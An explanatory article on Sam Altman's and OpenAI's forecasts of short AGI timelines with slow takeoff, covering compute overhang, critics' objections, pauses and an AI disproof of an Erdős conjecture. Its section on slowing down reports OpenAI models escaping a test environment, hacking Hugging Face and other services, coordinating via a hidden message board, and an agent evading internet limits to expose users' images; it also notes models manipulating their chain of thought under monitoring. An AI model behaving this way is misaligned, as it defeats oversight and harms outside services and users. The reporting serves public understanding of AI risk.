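# Sam Altman and OpenAI's forecasts of short timelines with slow takeoff

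## What "short timelines" and "slow takeoff" mean, and what kinds of claim OpenAI made

Sam Altman is the chief executive and a cofounder of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. When OpenAI began in December 2015, Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and he co-chaired OpenAI with Elon Musk. In the announcement quoted in the Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the founders said they wanted to advance "digital intelligence" in the way that would most benefit humanity, and to spread it widely. By 2023 OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity.

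In February 2023, Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. In June 2025, he announced in *The Gentle Singularity* that the "takeoff" had started. That October, the company gave dates for its plans to automate its own research. Whether any of this has held up depends first on what "short timelines" and "slow takeoff" mean, and their meanings are less settled than they look.

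### The basic terms

In 2023, OpenAI defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The definition doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or who runs the test, so two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

Superintelligence is a later stage, in which AI is far more capable than the best humans at most intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the term. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, described it as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas.

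A timeline is the time from now until AGI arrives, so a person with "short timelines" expects it within years. A takeoff is the passage from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. The two are independent, so short timelines can go with a slow takeoff, as they would if AGI arrived in 2028 but took twenty years to produce anything much stronger. Altman's 2023 post therefore uses a two-by-two matrix, with short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff.

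The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement (RSI). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes RSI as the idea that AI models can design and build the next, more capable generation with little human help. A model does some of the research that produces a better model, the better model does more of the research for its successor, and each round may take less time than the one before. The rounds may not get shorter if the work has to wait for chips or for experiments that can't be sped up.

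A sudden jump could also come from a compute overhang, meaning computing power already in place that a new AI method could use at once. If researchers discovered how to run an AGI on 10,000 chips, a world with 20,000 suitable chips could immediately run two copies, while a world with 10 million could run a thousand.

### What counts as slow

In 2023, Altman described takeoff speed as how quickly capability grows "from the initial AGI to more powerful successor systems". He gave no number of months or years to divide slow from fast. Bostrom gave ranges, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. On that scale, a five-year takeoff is moderate, though many people would now call it slow.

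In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. This is a strange use of "slow", because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. At 3 percent a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

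Christiano measures takeoff from before AGI exists because he thinks the real disagreement is about that period. He argues that "it's easier to build a crappier version of something", and that a crappier AGI would have almost as big an impact as the finished one, so the world would already be in upheaval when AGI arrived. People who predict a fast takeoff expect the world to look fairly normal until somebody suddenly has an overwhelming advantage. Christiano thought their best argument was that a modest difference between chimpanzee and human brains made an enormous difference in what the two species can do. He found it weak because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers will be trying to make each model useful.

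AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for a takeoff that was fast in Christiano's sense, meaning that the economy doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, one of which coincides with the beginning of agriculture. Estimates for such distant periods are very rough, so these two cases may not be real. The absence of later cases is better evidence, though it comes from an economy without AI.

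Altman's measure and Christiano's can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that weaker AI spreads through the economy from 2030 and output grows about 19 percent a year until the first AGI appears.

| Date | World output (January 2030 = 100) | State of AI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 100 | Useful, well short of AGI |
| January 2034 | 200 | First AGI |
| April 2034 | 218 | Successors far more capable than the best humans |
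| January 2035 | 280 | Superintelligence entering industry |
| January 2036 | 560 | Superintelligence in use across the economy |

Output doubles over the four years to January 2034, then doubles within a single year for the first time during 2035. The takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. By Altman's measure it lasts three months, which is fast in any ordinary sense. The reverse can also happen. If the first AGI came in 2030 and had no much stronger successor for fifteen years, while output grew 3 percent a year and then doubled during 2046, the takeoff would be slow by Altman's measure and fast by Christiano's.

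The measures give different results because some track what AI can do and others track its effect on the world. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* calls these "capabilities takeoff speed" and "impact takeoff speed". The researcher Tom Davidson uses a third measure, the time from AI that could automate 20 percent of jobs to AI that could automate all of them. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that "could" matters because companies may take much longer to adopt such systems than developers take to build them.

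The LessWrong forum post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that the term is misleading. AI is more capable at every earlier date on the "slow" path than on the fast one, so a slow takeoff can reach the same point sooner. The post suggests "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements, partly out of worry that policymakers will hear "slow" and conclude that they have plenty of time, which seems a fair concern. Altman has also used "takeoff" loosely. By his 2023 wording, a takeoff begins with the first AGI, but in June 2025 he declared it under way while describing the AI of the day as "something close to AGI".

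### Preferences, forecasts and targets

In 2023, Altman wrote that AGI could come soon or far in the future, that the takeoff could be slow or fast, and that many at OpenAI thought short timelines and slow takeoff were the safest of the four combinations. This is a preference, so the date AGI arrives can't prove it wrong. If AGI arrived in 2050 and took off over a weekend, short timelines and slow takeoff could still have been the safest combination.

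Evidence against the reasons for preferring short timelines and slow takeoff would count against the preference itself. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* identifies the most important reason, which is that an early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely. Early AGI has no advantage in itself, because if the takeoff were equally slow either way, having more years to prepare would look safer. Evidence that reaching AGI sooner leaves just as much risk of a sudden jump would therefore seriously weaken the preference, even before AGI exists.

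Unlike a preference, a forecast can be checked against what happens. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems able to figure out novel insights. A year without such systems would count against that forecast but not refute it, because he said only "likely". His next prediction, that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, is much weaker, since a year without those robots would be compatible with it. Checking forecasts like these also requires some agreement on what counts as a novel insight or a real-world task, preferably before the results come in.

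OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a target, meaning something the company intends to achieve. OpenAI could miss it for quite different reasons. The research might prove harder than the company thought, or OpenAI might stop for safety reasons, as it has said it would if it found a risk unacceptable. If it stopped for safety, outsiders would learn little about how fast AI can improve, and the miss would arguably be to the company's credit.

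Claims of success are also a problem, because the company that sets a target also defines it and measures the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, according to "our measurements", the company reached an earlier target of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. That qualification is honest, and it also shows how much the claim depends on the company's own account.

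Altman has sometimes mixed forecasts with goals and preferences. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, recounts that when Altman announced the two dated goals in October 2025, he said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would meet them. That is a weak forecast, but Altman also called the goals the core thrust of the company's research programme. In the 2023 post, he expressed a preference for a slow takeoff but forecast that even if the transition to superintelligence started slowly, "we expect it to happen pretty quickly in the final stages". Read alone, the post's sentence about the safest combination could easily be mistaken for a prediction that takeoff would be slow throughout.

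### What Altman wrote in 2015

About nine months before OpenAI began, Altman published two blog posts on what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he described its development as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine pursuing some unrelated goal might wipe people out without malice because it could use the resources they were using, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. He added that he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

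Altman did not commit to either a sudden or a gradual takeoff. He wrote that progress "may look relatively slow and then all of a sudden go vertical", but added in brackets that it might be so gradual that people would barely perceive it. He doubted anyone who felt sure whether machine intelligence was ten years away or a hundred, because of the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

In the follow-up, *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015), Altman leaned towards "probably still decades away" and suggested how readers could make their own guess. The first step was to estimate when computers will be able to simulate a brain with 100 trillion synapses and neurons that fire five times a second, or about 500 trillion signals a second. The second was to consider the algorithms, where he saw surprising progress but thought unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from unlabelled data,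 was still a weak point.

Most of the second post is about regulation, and Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported on it that week. Altman wanted governments to monitor the groups developing such systems and to fund safety research. He also suggested requiring human intervention before each new iteration of self-improving software. He hoped regulation would slow down the bad actors and speed up the good ones. He thought the possible upside was enormous but not the default outcome. That June he told a conference audience that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015) relayed the remark from Business Insider in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*.

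The tone of these posts is very different from that of the later essays. But Altman never predicted a sudden takeoff outright in the posts, and he had already mentioned in brackets the gradual path he would later describe with confidence.

### Who is speaking

*The Gentle Singularity* is Altman's own essay, published on his blog, though he often uses "we" in it to mean OpenAI. His remark on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity", was also a personal statement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported it in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, along with an outside analyst's disagreement.

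*Planning for AGI and beyond* is harder to classify. OpenAI published it as a statement of company plans, but it names Altman as its only author. It attributes the view about the safest combination to "many of us", which does not commit the whole staff or the company to that view. Altman thanked several people, including Christiano, for reading drafts, but this does not show that they agreed with the post, and it does not use Christiano's definition of takeoff.

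The dated targets are OpenAI's, although Altman announced them. The company reported on its progress in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026 with no individual author. Constantin (2026) reported in *We now have an AI research intern* that Altman repeated the claim about the intern on 29 September at DevDay, OpenAI's developer event.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) under his own name on the same day as the company's post. He wrote that internal results gave him a strong expectation that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, which is a less reassuring forecast than Altman's. He also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common across the industry until developers shared a set of safety standards. The company's post commits OpenAI only to slowing or stopping its own work where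 it finds that it cannot make a system safe enough.

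## The 2023 argument that AGI is safer if it comes soon and improves slowly

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman favored short timelines and a slow takeoff. He wrote that shorter timelines "seem more amenable to coordination", and he thought they would make a slow takeoff more likely by leaving "less of a compute overhang". A slower takeoff, he argued, would give people more time to solve the safety problem "empirically" and to adapt.

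Altman returned to the matrix in March 2023 on Lex Fridman's podcast. In passages transcribed in *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* (2023), he called slow takeoff with short timelines "the most likely good world". He also said that OpenAI made decisions with that world in mind and tried to push for it, so the preference was company strategy by then.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
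|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Safest, according to many at OpenAI | Altman was "very afraid" of it |
| Long timelines | Altman thought it hard to achieve | Altman was "very afraid" of it, and a large overhang would make it likelier |

Laid out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. If AGI comes soon, the groups building it can coordinate more easily.
2. If AGI comes soon, less computing power will be waiting for it.
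3. With less computing power waiting, the first AGI can't improve as suddenly.
4. A slower takeoff gives researchers time to study real systems and gives everyone else time to adapt.
5. Time gained during the takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it.

Altman gives no reason for the first step in that sentence. But in a note to the post, he counted it as a gift that AGI seemed to need huge amounts of compute, because the world would then know who was working on it. By that reasoning, coordination gets harder as chips get cheaper and more groups can afford to try building AGI.

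Altman left out the fifth step, and the argument fails without it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* includes it and warns that even if the first four steps are all true, something else could improve safety more.

Altman hedged the argument with "many of us", "seem" and "more likely". He also expected the final stages to go quickly, which is harder to reconcile with the argument. People would then have plenty of time with the weaker systems but very little with the strongest, so the fourth step would work only if lessons from the weaker systems carried over. Altman has since said that he now thinks a fast takeoff is more likely than he once did, which makes the problem worse.

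### The overhang step in numbers

Suppose that the computers available in some year could run 1,000 copies of an AGI if somebody knew how to build it, and that usable compute quadruples every year. These numbers are invented. The table compares a world where researchers discover the method that year with one where they discover the same method three years later.

| Year | Usable compute (year 0 = 1) | Copies, if the method arrives in year 0 | Copies, if it arrives in year 3 |
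|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 16,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 64 | 64,000 | 64,000 |

The delay makes the jump 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times larger. Both worlds have 64,000 copies in year 3, but without the delay people have had three years to get used to smaller numbers, while with it all 64,000 can start on the same day. The fifth step matters so much because the gentler path gives up three years of preparation before any AGI exists.

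The example assumes that the method could be found in either year, however much compute there is. If AGI instead requires a minimum amount of compute, it will arrive when somebody has that much, with little to spare whatever the date. AI progress has looked somewhat more like this second case. Pachocki writes that algorithmic progress tends to accompany access to compute, and describes new algorithms as discoveries made in the course of scaling. To the extent that he is right, a delay creates less overhang than the table suggests.

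Building AGI early doesn't remove the overhang either, because training a model usually takes far more chips than running it. If training occupies 100,000 chips and each finished copy needs ten, the developer can start 10,000 copies on the day training ends, without buying more chips. An early AGI might also attract enough money for its developer to outbid everyone else for existing chips. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lists sudden increases in capital, new computing technology and regulation among the possible causes of a jump in compute.

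A second version of the argument is about algorithms instead of chips. Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, guessed that OpenAI might have something like it in mind, though he hadn't asked. He imagined that people could probably handle and learn from an AI with an IQ of 200, but might not be able to with one at 1,000. If human researchers have already found most of the easy algorithmic improvements, the first AI can reach the second level only by getting more computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If they haven't, it can find the improvements itself and get there before anyone notices. Doing lots of research now would therefore leave few easy improvements for the AI to find. This works only if few remain once people have looked hard, and nobody knows whether that is so.

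### What Soares and Alexander objected to

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, commented on a draft of Altman's post and later published his comments. He agreed with much of it, including the expectation of a quick final stage. He mainly disagreed that releasing a series of weak systems would make the transition gradual. He expected a sharp change for reasons largely unrelated to how companies release their products, and he doubted that experience with weak systems would help with problems that people have only one chance to get right.

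If Soares is right, short timelines with a slow takeoff may be the safest combination but impossible to achieve. A company that rushed towards it would instead get short timelines and a fast takeoff, which Altman feared. The many releases since 2023 don't show whether Soares is right, because he was predicting a sharp change at a later stage.

Soares also thought that capabilities were already far ahead of safety work. He argued that if progress had stopped in early 2023, researchers would have had many years of work to do understanding the systems they already had. He suspected that continuous deployment was a rationalization for continuing enjoyable research. He felt that Altman had reworded some passages to accommodate views like his without engaging with the arguments for them.

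Alexander used forecasts to estimate how much time hurrying would take from safety researchers. In 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043, but by the time he wrote they expected it in 2031, which left researchers eight years instead of twenty. He thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, but if the change was real, the extra time during takeoff would have to be worth more than the twelve years lost before it, which he doubted. The researchers he had spoken to already had as much work as they could handle with existing models, and one of them said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

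He also pointed out that Altman's case for gradual change doesn't support going at full speed. A company that wanted society to adapt would wait to release each new system until people had adjusted to the last one and researchers had learned what they could from it. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. Altman told Fridman that OpenAI deployed systems early, while they were weak, to give people as much time as possible to adapt. This is a decent reason to avoid developing AI in secret and releasing it all at once, but it doesn't explain the short gaps between releases.

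Altman has better evidence on learning from real systems. Pachocki gives two examples of safety methods that came out of work on capabilities. One is training models on human feedback, which made the early AI assistants usable. The other is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which became possible only once reasoning models existed. Researchers would have developed neither method if they had paused that work in 2019. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. The extra time in a slow takeoff is less useful if systems become harder to study as the takeoff proceeds.

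### OpenAI's own demand for compute

Someone worried about a compute overhang would presumably not want the world's stock of chips to grow faster than necessary. But news outlets reported in early 2024 that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip manufacturing, and in October 2025 he said OpenAI's planned computing capacity would cost about $1.4 trillion.

By the argument's own logic, faster growth in compute makes any delay more dangerous, including a decision to stop for safety. If new construction raised the growth of usable compute from fourfold to sixfold a year, a three-year delay would make the jump 216 times larger instead of 64 times.

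The obvious reply is that compute leaves no overhang if developers use it as soon as it is built. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it needed the capacity for existing ones, so the company had no large stock of idle chips. If developers put each year's new chips straight into the best models they can build, capabilities should grow along with the chips, leaving less room for a jump.

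The reply works as long as progress keeps coming from scale. But if somebody finds a much better method, it hardly matters whether the chips were already in use, because their owners can quickly switch them to it. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI moved a large share of its training compute from one model to others within a week.

So the building programme doesn't flatly contradict the overhang argument, but the argument isn't a reason for it. Pachocki's explanation is simpler. He says the company concluded around 2017 that computing power drives progress, and sought far more of it than originally planned because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence how AGI turned out. In 2023 Alexander raised the possibility that OpenAI was a normal corporation acting for normal corporate reasons, and its demand for chips fits that reading at least as well as it fits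 a plan to keep the overhang small.

### Slowing down at critical junctures

In OpenAI's 2023 post, Altman wrote that coordination between developers to "slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important, even if the technical problem of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) did not require it. He added that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used to create new models.

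Limiting the compute developers use for training is hard to reconcile with the worry about overhang, because unused compute builds up if chip factories carry on as before. A short pause does little harm. With usable compute growing fourfold a year, a two-week pause would add about 5 percent to the stock, while a year-long pause would quadruple it. A long slowdown would therefore need either to restrict data centre construction as well or to end gradually.

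The commitment faced its first serious test in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during what Altman called "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models had broken out of a controlled test environment and also attacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees didn't know about (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

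OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its largest planned run was still on hold and that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Forlini noted that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

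On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities, so it imposed a second restriction, allowing Astra to run only in more secure environments. Over the next week, by OpenAI's figures, the share of graphics chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The rise offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that total use dropped by only around 2 percent.

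The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) summed this up as "The compute moved rather than stopped." That is a fair description of August, but in July the first restrictions sharply reduced the compute used for reinforcement learning. The purpose of the August rules was to move work off Astra, the model that OpenAI was most worried about. They reduced its use but did very little to slow the company's training as a whole. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the finding.

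Altman had said in August that he still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Yicai, relayed that remark and reported that some online commenters asked how outsiders could check that the safety work was complete. One wondered whether laboratories would start blaming safety for training runs that had simply gone badly. These doubts have no good answer without outside inspection.

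OpenAI later disclosed that it had again paused work in September, this time on training and evaluating its most capable model. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the pause followed several more incidents, including one in which an agent got around limits on its internet access and exposed users' images. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI will accept some delay when its own systems misbehave. OpenAI made each of these decisions alone, whereas Altman had written in 2023 about developers slowing down together.

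### Calls for a joint slowdown

Altman was calling for international coordination on AI before the Hugging Face attack. On 8 June, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Pachocki called for an international organization that could coordinate the leading developers, including by "slowing frontier development when needed". They conceded that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". At the start of July, Altman wrote in the Financial Times to propose a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and give countries and companies that followed the rules access to the technology (as described in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026).

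The attack convinced more people. Fortune (2026) reported a week later that over 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if it ever became necessary. Alexander had anticipated something like this in 2023 in what he called the fire alarm argument. A frightening accident that people survive might persuade rival developers to agree to a truce, and going faster now might make the accident happen longer before the really dangerous systems arrive. He thought five years' warning would be far more useful than five months'. The Hugging Face attack looks like such an alarm, but nobody can yet tell how much warning it gave.

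In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki went further than Altman had in 2023. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted further development to be conditional on mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. He thought the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other AI.

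Kahn found this circular, since the proposed answer to the danger of powerful AI is more powerful AI. Pachocki said that the need for defences must not become an excuse for recklessness. The two positions are compatible if developers can agree which models they need for defence and stop there, but he didn't say how they would decide. OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because, he wrote, that was the only way to remain at the frontier, although he did not think the field as a whole should greatly speed up AI research. This describes a race, which counts against the idea that short timelines make coordination easier. Alexander had noticed the same pattern in 2023, when rivals matched OpenAI's language models within months.

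Three days later, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that safety standards should come first where they conflict with capability growth. Siddiqui reported that at a staff meeting Altman had discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival companies, though getting them to agree might be difficult. By early December 2026 the companies had announced no shared rule for when to slow down.

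In the latest proposal, made at the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would raise the cap as their confidence in safety grew. The proposal came hours after Amodei called for legislation to slow frontier development. 凤凰网 reported that Altman and Brockman did not explain how anyone would enforce the cap. They offered perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for capability thresholds, but Pachocki acknowledged that it is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture much of what models gain from reasoning.

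## The Gentle Singularity's predictions and Altman's changing view of takeoff speed

In 2023, Altman described the kind of takeoff he wanted, and by the time he wrote *The Gentle Singularity*, he believed takeoff had already begun. He expected three feedback loops to speed it up, and he thought people would cope because they get used to almost anything.

### Three feedback loops

The feedback loop that matters most to OpenAI is AI speeding up AI research. Altman wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive with AI, and that existing tools would help researchers build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because the AI was not yet rewriting its own code unaided. To run this loop without human help, AI would have to choose research questions, design and run experiments, and judge the results.

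Any work left to people limits how fast research can go. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast. Altman mentions the possibility of doing a decade's research in a month, which would be 120 times as fast. To reach that speed, AI would have to do more than 99 percent of the work.

In another loop, AI earns revenue, which pays for data centres that run more AI. This can start before anything is automated, since ordinary builders and chip factories can do the work. But the loop needs investors as long as revenue doesn't cover the cost of construction, and it would also need robots to outpace the construction industry.

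Altman imagines people making the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". The robots would then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip factories and data centres. This loop requires by far the most automation. If a million robots could build another million in a year, and every new robot joined in, there would be about a billion after ten years. If they could make everything except their own motors, their numbers could grow only as fast as human-run factories supplied the motors.

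The newsletter fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, took the essay seriously as a forecast built on several loops running at once. The loops would reinforce one another, but a shortage in one would slow the others.

### Is it one smooth curve?

Altman wrote that exponential progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve. This is true of a steady exponential, which has no special point where it turns upward. If AI capability, on some scale, doubled every year, a person in 2025 would see a 1,024-fold increase ahead over the next ten years, and a person in 2035 would see the same.

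A decade of research in a year or a month would break this pattern. On the same invented scale, a decade of research is worth ten doublings:

| Pace of research | Time to double | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 year | 2 times |
| A decade's research in a year | About 5 weeks | 1,024 times |
| A decade's research in a month | About 3 days | About 10^36 times |

The pace in the bottom row is absurd, because either it could not last a year or a decade's worth of research effort would not bring a decade's worth of progress. But even the middle row is a sharp acceleration, as Altman partly concedes when he writes that the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different".

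Capability can also grow smoothly without growing gently. If the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, capability passes every finite level within two years. Mathematicians call a point where a quantity goes to infinity a singularity, and this curve reaches one without any jumps. Real systems would hit some limit first. Whether growth is gentle depends on whether the doubling time shrinks, and Altman's research loop is a reason to expect that it will.

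### Mowshowitz's criticism and the best defence of "gentle"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thanked Altman for publishing the essay and then criticized it passage by passage in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. Altman had written that being close to superintelligence felt much less weird than it should. Mowshowitz answered that the world becomes weird only once superintelligence is built, and he called the present the "calm before the storm". Altman had also written that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz pointed out that people did those things in 1000 BC, so Altman was predicting little more than that people will be alive.

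Mowshowitz's most serious objection is to Altman's argument that people will adapt as they did after the industrial revolution, when they found new jobs. Mowshowitz replied that earlier machines were tools, while a superintelligence would also do the new jobs. In chess, a person working with a computer could for a short time beat a computer playing alone, but then the person stopped adding anything. Altman's answer is that people care about other people and not much about machines. Mowshowitz accepts that some work only counts if a human does it, so they differ over how much of the economy such work could support.

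Mowshowitz also complained that Altman planned to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, but didn't explain how to solve alignment. He saw a conflict between giving users a lot of freedom and having AI act on what people collectively want.

The best defence of "gentle" is that society changes more slowly than AI does. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) noted that daily life changed little when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine converses like a person. OpenAI expected rapid progress in AI but thought daily life would feel "surprisingly constant" because the way people live has a lot of inertia. Mowshowitz, who partly agrees, said 2025 lacked weirdness because most people don't know what AI can do and don't try to find out.

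This defence works for changes that depend on people adopting AI. It is much weaker for the research loop, because a laboratory can use a new model in its own research immediately, however slowly everyone else adopts it. It fails for accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models in July 2026, which didn't depend on customers adopting the models. Altman had ended his essay by hoping that humanity would pass "uneventfully" through superintelligence, which already looked doubtful by the time of the attack.

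### Agents in 2025

Altman's prediction for 2025 mostly described something he thought had already happened, since he wrote in June that the year had "seen the arrival" of agents that could do real cognitive work. He was right about programming. In November, OpenAI said that AI could do software tasks that take a person more than an hour, whereas a few years earlier it could only do tasks that take a person a few seconds. In February 2026, OpenAI said that its coding model Codex 5.3 had helped to develop itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*.

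Other office work has changed less, even for Altman. In August 2026, he told the podcaster David Senra that he still scrolled through his inbox looking for the least painful message to open, though he had a better way to do it. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reported the conversation.

### Novel insights in 2026: the unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. A large square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four neighbours one unit away and each pair is shared by two points.

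Erdős did better by shrinking the spacing. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, a step of three across and four up is exactly one unit long, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge then has 12 partners, which makes about 6n pairs. A spacing of 1/65 gives 36 partners and about 18n pairs. But the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. It grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, so the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the extra part would shrink towards zero for any arrangement, and most experts agreed.

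For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Its proof gave no value for δ. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* and obtained a δ of about 6 × 10^-38. One of them, Will Sawin, later showed that δ can be 0.014. Both values are small, but any fixed δ above zero refutes the conjecture because it doesn't shrink as n grows.

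Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model used more complicated number systems whose members form a grid in many dimensions. It then flattened a piece of that grid onto the plane to get the required points. The proof uses systems in which a number of length one keeps that length in every coordinate, so many unit steps fit inside a limited region.

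Each added dimension multiplies the number of points by at most a fixed amount A, and the average number of partners per point by at least a fixed amount B, which is greater than 1. In f dimensions there are therefore at most A^f points, with at least B^f partners each on average. B^f equals A^f raised to a power δ, which is the same for every f. If A were 10,000 and B were 10, for example, δ would be a quarter, but the real values of A and B give a much smaller δ.

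The hard part is keeping B above 1. The proof combines prime factors in the number system in a huge number of ways and sorts the combinations into far fewer classes, so many combinations must share a class. Comparing those combinations produces numbers of length one. The proof also needs number systems of ever higher dimension whose grids don't become too sparse. Number theorists already knew how to build these using infinite class field towers. The new idea was to let the dimension grow without limit, whereas Erdős had in effect stayed with one system.

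OpenAI had been testing a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specially for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős's problems. Alon and colleagues write that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. The nine mathematicians checked the proof, but outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, so they can vouch for the result but not for every detail of how the model reached it.

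Mathematicians disagreed somewhat about how original the result was. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Timothy Gowers said no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Melanie Matchett Wood thought the assembled experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one, and she criticized the model for not crediting similar ideas in earlier work. Daniel Litt thought the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had missed a fairly direct approach, but he guessed that such cases are "actually not that rare".

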